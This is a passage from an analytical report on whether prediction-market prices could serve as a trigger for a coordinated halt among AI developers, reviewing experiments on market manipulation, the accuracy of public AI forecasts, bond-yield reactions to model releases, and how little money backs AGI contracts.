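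Regulators' private information did more harm than good when conversion raised the asset's value. Traders tended to assume that regulators always knew the true value, although the instructions said otherwise. If the asset is worth $4, for example, traders expect an informed regulator to convert it, so they pay close to $6. A regulator who doesn't know the value sees $6, concludes that the asset is sound and does not convert it. Such errors were common enough to outweigh the benefit in periods when regulators did know the value. AI developers could face the same problem, because traders know that the companies test their own models but can only guess what the tests found. Regulators who could wait did so too often for the good of the market, because they wanted to avoid a wrong conversion.

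The two experiments' results differ somewhat on whether a fixed rule or a human regulator does better. Davis and colleagues suggested that a rule might be preferable because regulators erred over a wider range of values. In the other experiment, which made fewer errors depended on how conversion affected the asset's value. When conversion lowered the value, regulators made fewer errors than the rule, except that the two did about equally well when regulators could wait. When conversion raised the value, the rule made fewer errors in every version.

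Since a corrective halt belongs with the second case, this modestly favours a mechanical 50-cent trigger over a committee that meets to interpret the price. The support is only modest because the fixed rule was still often wrong near the threshold, and the regulators were students who mostly had only the price to go on, while a developer's board can ask its own engineers. The traders in these sessions also had no reason to push the price across the threshold.

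### Traders paid to mislead

In an experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders a reason to push the price up. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes how it worked. An asset could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half were told the other, so together they knew the answer. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. The rest knew that this group wanted a high price and allowed for it in their own trading, and the manipulation failed.

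Oprea and four co-authors then asked whether manipulators could fool people who only watch the market, as a government or a company board would. Their asset was worth 0 or 100, and each trader received a clue that was right two times in three. Observers, who had no clues and could not trade, watched the prices, guessed the value, and earned money if they were right. In some markets, manipulators received a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a shared target, either 0 or 100, which the experimenters chose without regard to the truth. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers were as accurate with manipulators in the market as without them, and did better than chance in both cases.

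Deck, Lin and Porter suspected that these manipulators had been too weak because trading losses reduced their earnings. They designed their experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders with 300 units of money each received clues of the same kind, over 20 periods of three minutes. Forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two possible outcomes, so the split showed which outcome they favoured and how confident they were. The manipulator had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market, and knew the asset's true value. Her trading profits and losses didn't affect her pay. She earned $6.25 if forecasters put half their budget on the wrong outcome and $12.50 if they put all of it there.

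Four people who had done well as traders in an earlier session took turns as the manipulator in 16 of the 20 periods. Thirty forecasters watched. The traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present but not when. Two comparison sessions each had ten forecasters and no manipulators. One of these gave traders extra cash to check whether more money alone would change the results.

The manipulators succeeded. The correlation between the average price and the value implied by all the traders' clues was 0.69 and 0.59 in the comparison sessions, but 0.02 with manipulators, so the price no longer reflected the traders' information. Forecasters who were new to the experiment did worse than chance and tended to put more money on the wrong outcome than on the right one. The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the periods when they were active, although they had no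 reason to try, so they mostly avoided the losses that are supposed to deter manipulation. The ordinary traders lost 9% on average.

Some manipulators pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and another kept it flat by accepting nearly every offer. Together they took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The remaining offers still carried information, and the five most successful forecasters relied on the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell rather than on prices. The developers could in principle tie their trigger to that balance. But a manipulator who knew this could post offers she did not expect anyone to accept, and Deck and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold if manipulators did this.

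Even without manipulation, prices would have made a poor trigger. Deck and colleagues' figures for each period show that the traders' combined clues implied a value below 50 in 22 periods of the two comparison sessions, yet the average price was 50 or higher in 18 of them. Prices tended to be about 10 points higher when the asset was worth 100 than when it was worth nothing, so an observer who had seen many periods could learn to interpret them. But a rule that triggered action at a price of 50 would have done so in nearly every period. An exchange with thousands of past contracts can be checked for this kind of bias, but developers could not run the same AI milestone 20 times to find the right threshold.

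The three experiments differ in several ways that favour the manipulators in the last one.

| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Oprea and co-authors | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What manipulators earned | Trading profits plus a bonus for a high price | Trading profits plus a bonus for misleading observers | Only a bonus for misleading forecasters |
| Manipulators active at once | Several | Several | One, with a third of the money |
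| Direction of the push | Upwards, as the other traders knew | Towards a target unrelated to the truth | Whatever would mislead forecasters |
| Outcome | Manipulation failed | Manipulation failed | Manipulation succeeded |

When several manipulators share a goal, each would prefer that the others pay to move the price, so a lone manipulator with a large budget has an advantage. Traders can also correct for manipulation more easily when they know its direction. Deck and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once, so their experiment can't show which mattered most or how much money a manipulator needs. They also ran each version only once, so the finding depends on a single group of eight traders.

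A developer that expects to lose its lead in a halt looks more like the manipulator in the later experiment than those in the earlier ones. It would treat trading losses as a business expense, and it would know more than most traders about how close the milestone was. But the other traders would know that it wanted a low price, which puts them partly in the position of the traders in the 2006 experiment. If another developer had fallen behind and wanted a halt, they couldn't be sure which way the price was being pushed.

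*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives a theoretical argument that manipulation can also improve prices. A trader who pushes the price for her own purposes makes it more profitable to be well informed, because informed traders can take the other side of her bad trades. More people then gather information. This could not be tested properly in the laboratory, where the number of traders was fixed at eight, their budgets were capped, and their clues were the only information, so an obvious mispricing couldn't attract an expert with money. Exchanges that anyone can join are a better test.

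### Suspicion without manipulation

In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) studied managers who chose a policy after seeing a market price. When manipulators were present, managers underused the information the price still contained. Suspicion of manipulation also made them trust the market less and choose worse policies, even when there was no manipulator.

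Deck and colleagues saw something similar among people who had been forecasters in an earlier session. In the manipulated market, these forecasters moved their money slightly against price changes, while beginners and former traders moved theirs with the price. Neither approach worked, and the experienced forecasters did no better than guessing.

Distrust of the price would do more damage to a joint halt than to one manager's decision. In the earlier example, each of three developers halts only if it thinks the chance that both rivals will halt is above 80%. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 10% chance that any given rival will dismiss the price as manipulated, and treats the two rivals' judgements as independent. It then puts the chance that both will act on the price at 81%. If the 10% rises to 11%, that chance falls to 79% and nobody halts. The developers would all have seen the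 same price, and each might privately believe it, but they would lack common knowledge that everyone took it seriously. Anyone who opposed a halt could try to prevent it by spreading rumours of manipulation, without making a trade.

### Random bets on 817 markets

The largest field experiment took place on Manifold, a site where users write their own questions and bet on them in a currency called Mana. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 of its markets to three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" until the price rose 5 percentage points, in the second they bought "no" until it fell 5 points, and they left the third alone. They placed the bets between December 2023 and April 2024, then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more at 60 days.

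The main difficulty with historical cases is that nobody can know what the price would have done without the manipulation. Random assignment avoids this, because any lasting difference between the "yes" and "no" groups has to come from the bets. The gap between the groups started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and, in the markets that were still open, 5.9 after 60 days. The 60-day figure, 59% of the original gap, is the least certain. Prices drift over time, so the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 81%.

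Upward pushes seemed to last longer than downward ones. After a week, prices in the "yes" group were 4.4 points above those in the untouched markets, while those in the "no" group were 3.1 points below. The difference could be due to chance, but it would matter for a trigger that goes off when a price rises.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model offers two explanations for why random bets affect prices for so long. The first is that traders who disagree with the new price bet against it, but they are cautious and have limited money, so they stop before they have pushed it all the way back. In simulations, 40% of a 5-point push faded with 11 traders, and 82% faded with 61. The second is that traders may take a price rise as a sign that someone knows something, so they raise their own estimates and have less reason to bet against it. In the extreme case where everyone adopts the market price as their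 own estimate, none of the push fades.

Under the model, busier markets and those with an outside source of probabilities should recover faster. The shares of the push that remained after a week mostly fit this prediction. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none.

| Type of market | Share left | Share left in the other markets | Probability by chance |
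|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 49% | 81% | 4% |
| More traders than the median | 67% | 83% | 6% |
| More comments than the median | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 53% | 77% | 10% |
| More total trading than the median | 69% | 81% | 19% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, though all five are in the expected direction. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways, because traders were not randomly assigned to them. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

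The comparison with Metaculus suggests an easy precaution, which is to have an independent forecast aggregate cover the same AI milestone as the market. Traders could judge the price against it, and the developers could require both numbers to cross the threshold before acting. A manipulator would then have to influence the forecasters as well as the market, although some forecasters would no doubt look at the price before giving their estimates.

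Mana could not be turned back into dollars, but this may not explain the result, because users could donate it to charity at a rate of 100 Mana to the dollar and many took this seriously. When Manifold announced that it would cut the rate to a tenth, it gave users a grace period to donate at the old rate, and the value of donations to the most popular charity rose more than 200-fold in the week after the announcement. Manifold's prices were also well calibrated on average, with events priced at around 40% happening about 40% of the time. The prices were still easy to push, so a good forecasting record does not show that an exchange would withstand manipulation.

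Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment when Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem at roughly one dollar per unit. This time they moved prices by 4 points, in case readers of their first draft had learned to recognise 5-point moves. Across 110 markets, the gap between prices pushed up and prices pushed down shrank from 8 points to 5.9 after a day and 4.6, or 58% of the original gap, after six days. The effect faded faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was small and these markets were somewhat busier. Among markets with recent trading, the two currencies gave similar results. The follow-up ended early because Manifold closed its Sweepcash markets on the day the researchers had planned to finish.

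### Why earlier bets disappeared

Before this, most economists believed that the effects of manipulation in real markets wear off quickly. Colin Camerer reached that conclusion in 1998 after placing random bets at racetracks. Racetracks pool all the money bet on a race and share it among the winning bettors, so a large bet on a horse shortens its odds. Camerer cancelled his bets about 12 minutes after making them, and within about 20 minutes their effect had disappeared.

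Camerer cancelled his racetrack bets, which removed them from the pool, so the odds would recover by themselves unless other bettors had followed him in the meantime. His test shows that few did. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets on Manifold in place and measured how much of the price change other traders reversed. Racetrack bettors also see similar races every day and probably have a fairly settled view of what the odds should be. A Manifold question about the future of AI may have no precedent, and a trader who sees the price rise can't easily tell a random bet from an informed one.

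Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf used a method closer to Rasooly and Rozzi's on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small research exchange, during the 2000 US presidential election. They also studied attempts to manipulate American election betting over the previous century. They found that in almost every case, prices moved at first and then quickly returned close to their earlier level.

Their own test consisted of 15 bets on two related markets, too few to detect a small lasting effect. With 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi's estimate of the gap after 30 days had a standard error of 0.9 points. With 15 separate markets that fluctuated as much, it would have been almost 7 points, about the size of the effect itself. Voters and traders in a presidential election also have a steady supply of polls, and Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that prices recover faster when people can compare them with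 an outside source. The effects of the Iowa trades may therefore well have faded faster than those on Manifold, but the test can't show that a push of a few points disappears completely.

Contracts on AI milestones seem more like Manifold's questions than like bets on a horse race or a presidential election. AI was the most common topic in the main experiment, with 103 of the 817 markets, but Rasooly and Rozzi do not report separate results for those markets.

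### From a $2 bet to an AI contract

The 14-day average in the running example protects the trigger against a one-day spike to 95 cents. But the field results suggest that a smaller push, which looks like ordinary news, can still set off the trigger if the price is already near the threshold. Suppose the milestone contract trades at 47 cents and someone pushes it to 52. If the push faded as slowly as on Manifold, the average over the next 14 days would be about 51 cents, and the developers would have to halt. If it faded at the faster rate of the Sweepcash markets, the average would be close to 50.

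The same trade in reverse could prevent a halt. A developer that wanted to carry on could sell whenever the price approached 50 cents, and would only need to persuade others that the milestone was a few points less likely. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they made only one trade in each market, and a real manipulator could make more trades of varying sizes. But they expect very large pushes to be less convincing and so less lasting, which would limit anyone trying to move the price from 20 cents to 50.

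It is hard to say how far these rates of decay apply to a serious AI contract, mainly because the experiments involved so little money. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. For a contract near 50%, a trader who fully undid a $2 push could expect to gain about 10 cents. In the Sweepcash markets, where the average bet was $15.72, the expected gain would have been around 60 cents. Automated trading programs were active on Manifold and might have been expected to collect even small sums, yet most of the push survived. Still, a push costing $1 million would leave tens of thousands of dollars for whoever corrected it, enough to pay for some research into whether the price was right.

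Rasooly and Rozzi's model gives a reason to doubt that bigger markets would be safer. Undoing a push of a given size costs more in a large market, and cautious traders may not want to risk that much. They might also assume that someone willing to spend $1 million knows something. The model predicts that a 4-point move would last longer in a large market than on Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi treat this as a conjecture that would be expensive to test, and it runs against their own finding that markets with more traders recovered faster. How long a push lasts is also a separate question from how much it costs to make, which depends on how much money stands behind the particular contract.

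The manipulators also had little to gain. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, a manipulator could earn at most $12.50 per period, whereas a 90-day halt could be worth billions of dollars to a developer or its rivals. Someone with that much at stake could hire traders, spread bets over many accounts and keep going for months. Opponents with as much to lose could do the same in the other direction. The experiments included no such opponents, and the other traders were ordinary participants who wanted to make a little money.

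Field markets also differ from a trigger because no action followed when Rasooly and Rozzi's bets moved a price. If a manipulator bought enough contracts to cause a halt, the halt would lower the value of her contracts, as in the earlier example of AI harm, and traders who recognized her plan could profit by selling to her. That should make manipulation more expensive, but it could also make the price harder to interpret, because traders would be guessing about the halt, the milestone and the manipulator together.

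Laboratory studies have tested these problems only one at a time. Davis and colleagues' markets had a trigger but no manipulators. Deck and colleagues included manipulators, but the forecasters' decisions could not change the asset's value. Combining the two would be fairly simple. Experimenters could take the version in which conversion pushes the price back, give one trader a large budget and a bonus for causing or preventing conversion, and vary the budget between sessions. Students would be a poor substitute for AI companies, but the experiments could at least measure how quickly errors increase with the manipulator's share of the money.

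## How well public forecasts have tracked AI progress

Developers who tie a halt to a forecast need the forecast to be roughly right even when nobody is trying to distort it. Public forecasts of AI go back several years, and their record is mixed. Forecasters have mostly expected AI systems to take longer to score well on difficult tests than they actually did. Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, have moved back and forth by years, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with AI.

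### Four tests and a moving date

In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked users of Metaculus for the date when a single AI system would be able to do four things:

- pass for a person in typed conversation, by the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard set of sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
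- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so a bundle of four separate programs doesn't count. A second Metaculus question, on the "first general AI", has stricter criteria, including a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, as well as robotic skills and high marks on tests of knowledge.

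The table shows the median date on both questions. The early 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of forecast pages. The last column applies the running example's threshold to the easier question. A median date before the end of 2027 means forecasters put the chance of the milestone by then at 50% or more.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | At least 50% by end of 2027? |
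|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 | Yes |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Yes |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Yes |
| February–March 2026 | April 2028 | April 2033 | No |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | No |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Yes |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI moved 16 months later. It's hard to find a matching slowdown in what the models could do. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, far beyond the level of the SAT. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game Pokémon Red in May 2026.

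Part of the shift comes from the passage of time alone. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a 25% chance on a date before 9 January 2026, 50% on one before 19 April 2027 and 75% on one before 5 June 2030. The question was still open at the end of January 2026, which ruled out the earliest quarter of those possibilities. The median of the rest was the original 62.5% point, which probably lay in 2028. A forecaster who learned nothing about AI after August 2025, except that the question had not resolved, would therefore also have moved the date to about 2028.

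The question's wording also matters, because the forecast is partly about when someone will bother to run the tests. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019. Nobody can easily confirm that a model trained on much of the web has seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and AI companies have little commercial reason to play *Montezuma's Revenge* under these rules. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the Atari game and the unified-system rule as reasons to bet against it. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, which has since passed.

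Forecasts from people who write their own definitions offer a check on this explanation. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, found that several prominent people pushed their AGI dates later in 2025, so some of that year's pessimism was probably about AI itself. But everyone it tracked who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, while the Metaculus median for weakly general AI kept moving later until at least July. Slower progress is hard to accept as the reason for that later shift.

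By 26 October 2026, the median on Metaculus had jumped back to 3 September 2027. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so a quarter of the combined forecast lay on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated, and others may think that a system already meets the criteria and is only awaiting a ruling. The chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 would be above 50% if the developers counted those past dates, and probably a little below 50% if they discarded them. They would have to agree in advance on such details and on whether a trigger met in 2025 could go off again.

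### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Many of its questions are about test scores that will be known within a year or two, so the answers are easier to check.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. OpenAI had released it nine days before the deadline, so some experts were predicting for 2030 a score that an existing model could already reach.

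The error was less serious than it sounds, because the hard set contained only 15 problems. An expert who forecast 14% expected about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and the chance that at least one model does this well by luck rises when several take the test. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

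The second case is the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes this figure for software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the highest figure for any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. More than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months had happened before the survey closed.

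This forecast has not yet been proved wrong, but the experts' longer-range forecast looks hard to defend. They gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, when Mythos was already less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

Forecasts from an earlier tournament were further off. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about long-term risks and the events that might precede them. The experts gave an 8.6% chance to the mathematics gold medal that AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These were three-year forecasts made before ChatGPT existed, and traders in a live market would have had time to correct them. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found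 that experts and superforecasters did about equally well across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so a developer can't avoid such misses just by choosing one group over the other.

People who expect AGI soon don't seem to be clearly better at forecasting AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

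Public forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Those of single test scores have mostly underestimated progress, whereas Metaculus once gave weakly general AI an even chance of arriving by October 2025. One good result from one model settles a benchmark question, but a question with several criteria stays open until a system meets all of them, which may include playing a 1980s video game. Developers therefore can't correct for the errors by moving every threshold from 50 cents to 30 or 70, because the right correction depends on how the question is written.

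### Five sources and one deadline

In the spring of 2026, a developer who wanted to know when the public expected AGI could have found any of these answers.

| Source | What has to happen | Even-chance date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes the four tests | April 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Two-hour Turing test, robotics and knowledge tests | April 2033 |
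| Manifold | Same criteria as the line above | 2036 (an average, not a median) |
| Expert panel | Most panellists agree that AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Same as the expert panel | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Kalshi | AI passes a Turing test before 2030 | None, since the contract has a single deadline |
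| Polymarket | Mostly which company will have the best model on a given day | None |

The panel's date needs correcting before it is compared with the others because it assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Including the other 20% moves the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. In a footnote, the Institute also describes AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is not the definition in the table.

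Most of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from these definitions. But Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copied its criteria from Metaculus, and its date was still about three years later than Metaculus's. The Manifold market shows an expected year, which is an average, and a few forecasts of very distant dates raise an average more than a median. Few people traded in the market, so its price may also have been inaccurate.

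With the running example's deadline of 31 December 2027, none of these sources would have triggered a halt that spring. The forecast date on Metaculus' easier question was about three months too late. A year earlier, the outcome would have depended on the source. In April 2025, a companion market listed on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 34%. The easier Metaculus question had been above 50% for the same deadline in February 2025 and was above it again in July. Developers using that question would have halted in early 2025, before GPT-5. Developers who had chosen Manifold, the expert panel or the harder Metaculus question would still not have halted by October 2026.

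So negotiating over the question and the source is in effect negotiating over whether to halt. A developer that wants to look cooperative without stopping can insist on the panel's definition, and one that has fallen behind can argue for the four tests. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviews forecasts by five kinds of experts and considers none of them especially reliable, so neither side could settle the argument by pointing to the forecasters with the best record.

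Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade with real money, contribute least to this comparison. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timelines Dashboard* lists the Kalshi contract on the Turing test, but passing that test would give developers little evidence about whether a system is dangerous. Asterisk (2026) published a study of both exchanges by the founder of FutureSearch, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus. He found dozens of AI markets, mostly about which lab would lead on a certain date, and judged them too poor to help anyone make a decision. For example, Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI rely on a leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer.

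### Before or after the release

The best-known AGI forecasts have taken much longer to react to news than the minutes that advocates of market triggers claim for prices. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The next day, a reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted that the Metaculus median for AGI was February 2033. It had been October 2032 in July, so forecasters had not moved it earlier ahead of the release. By 26 October it was November 2030, more than two years earlier, although the leading companies had endorsed a slower pace in the meantime. Other AI news may have contributed, and figures from three dates can't show whether the change took a day or a month.

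The Mythos model had a less clear effect in the spring. Between early 2026 and July, the forecast date for the first general AI moved six months earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved four months later. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found similar inconsistency across 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. In the six weeks around each release, the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier 17 times and later 13 times. Other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, suggest that even those 13 releases were, on average, good news about AI capabilities.

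A big shift can also build up gradually over a year. In early 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Metaculus's median forecast date for general AI was October 2031, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The expert panel's forecasts change even more slowly, because organisers have to repeat a survey to update them. The Institute waited nine months before asking again how much AI would change society by 2040, and the experts' average answer had risen by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

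Traders have done better with release dates. A Polymarket contract on the week in which OpenAI would release GPT-5 began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out (Björkegren, 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). Such early movement is useful, but a company's staff already know its release dates, whereas nobody knows when a milestone will arrive. Even professional investors can need time to work out how much a new model matters. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the sharp fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that commentators attributed to it came a week later.

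A delay of a few days hardly matters for a trigger with a 14-day averaging period, but a delay of several weeks does. If the forecast moves only after people have used and discussed a model, it loses much of its advantage over testing the model directly.

### Interest rates as a forecast

A developer who distrusts small markets could look at a very large one, the market for government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that interest rates should already show whether investors expect transformative AI. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect what investors know. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect AI to have killed them by then. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

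The textbook version is r = ρ + δ + γg, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone came to believe that growth would jump to 10% in ten years and stay there, the rate would be 11% once it did, and a 30-year bond bought today would yield about 8.3% a year on average. If they instead expected growth to stay at 2% but a 5% yearly risk of extinction to begin in ten years, the bond would yield about 6.3%.

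Real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth did not show up in interest rates.

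Even if the theory is right, this signal has a flaw as a trigger. A rate of 8% could mean that investors expect a boom or that they expect a catastrophe, and developers would want to halt only in the second case. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three economists, points out that both prospects raise rates.

Later models disagree even about whether expectations of transformative AI raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth because it will determine their share of AI labour, and expectations alone raise one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. That model allows for differences between households, which Andrews and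 Farboodi describe as a way the usual result can be reversed. If AI enriches people who own shares while the buyers of safe bonds expect to get poorer, those buyers save more and rates fall.

### What bonds did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested the idea by comparing US government bond yields around their 30 release dates with yields around randomly chosen dates in the same years. Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall was concentrated in the 17 cases where the Metaculus date moved earlier. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they calculated that chance would produce a result this large less than 1% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time over 30 days. They found no significant change around the other 13 releases.

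Most of the fall in rates came before the release, starting 10 to 15 trading days ahead. Outside testers sometimes have early access to a model, so news may have leaked. If so, the bond market reacted faster than Metaculus did in September 2026. But apparent good news about AI came with lower rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. In the standard model with γ set to 2, the average release would have cut expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It's strange that impressive new models would make investors expect less growth or less danger.

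Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question whether investors were lowering their growth expectations. Their research with a third author suggests that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, which would also lower yields. Two of Andrews and Farboodi's results count somewhat against this explanation. Yields on highly rated corporate bonds also fell, and the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

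Björkegren found a different complication when he added open models, whose weights anyone can download. They made up 23 of the 47 models in his sample. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones, and the change across all releases was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and the Metaculus date shifted by similar amounts around both. Whether that date had moved earlier or later, the distinction that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi, also made no clear difference in his data. He suggests that investors may care more about who profits from AI than about how capable it is, but allows that something unrelated to AI may have moved the yields.

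Share prices have been no clearer. A share can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future profits differently, so its price is harder to interpret than a bond yield. In Andrews and Farboodi's tests, the S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates. Björkegren found some signs that shares in large US technology companies did worse around open releases, but his estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

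The bond market may well be reacting to AI, and it would be extremely expensive to manipulate. But three developers can't set a threshold for bond yields when economists disagree about whether yields should rise or fall as the danger from AI grows.

### How many forecasts it takes

To trust a 50-cent threshold, developers would want to know that AI milestones priced at about 50 cents happen about half the time. If five out of ten such milestones happened, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Even 50 out of 100 would only narrow the range to between 40% and 60%. If the true rate were 65%, developers would need about 85 contracts to have a good chance of detecting that it wasn't 50%.

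Those figures are calculated as if each contract were an independent test, but AI contracts are not independent. A single strong model can settle questions about programming, mathematics and task length in the same week. Ten forecasts that all fail because of one unexpected advance provide little more evidence than one failed forecast. None of the AGI questions with the most forecasters has resolved yet.

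Exchanges have long records on subjects other than AI. The Asterisk study covered 5,703 settled markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author considered potentially useful, and found that their accuracy improved until early 2025 but not since. Most of these markets were about politics, the economy and conflicts, where traders can learn from many similar events. A good record on tariffs or interest rates shows that the exchange works but not that its traders understand AI.

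The developers' own trigger would make it harder to build a record of how accurate the forecasts are. They would halt each time the price reached 50 cents, and if the milestone then did not arrive by the deadline, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the halt had prevented the milestone.

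## How much money stands behind AI contracts, and what it costs to move them

Someone with a stake in a halt might pay to move a contract's price, however accurate the contract has been. The cost depends on how much money other people have put behind the contract, and contracts on AGI have attracted very little. In June 2026, a few thousand dollars could probably have pushed one of the best-known AGI contracts past 50 cents.

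### What traders have put in

Polymarket runs a contract that pays if OpenAI or one of its official representatives announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, 504 traders had exchanged $78,000 on this contract by June 2026, in 3,371 transactions averaging $23. The latest 25 entries in the trade list covered six days and totaled about $276, and some were two sides of the same trade. The contract's liquidity, which on such sites usually means the value of unfilled offers, was $9,139.

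Struct also shows that the same contract for 2025 had attracted $358,000 and 1,000 traders by the time it closed. The 2026 figures may have grown since June. OpenAI's president gave people a reason to trade in September, when he said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

Questions about AI companies attract much more money than questions about AGI. The table combines Struct's figures with figures from Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026), The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) and a Fortune report on computing contracts (2026).

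| Contract | Exchange | Date of figure | Traded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
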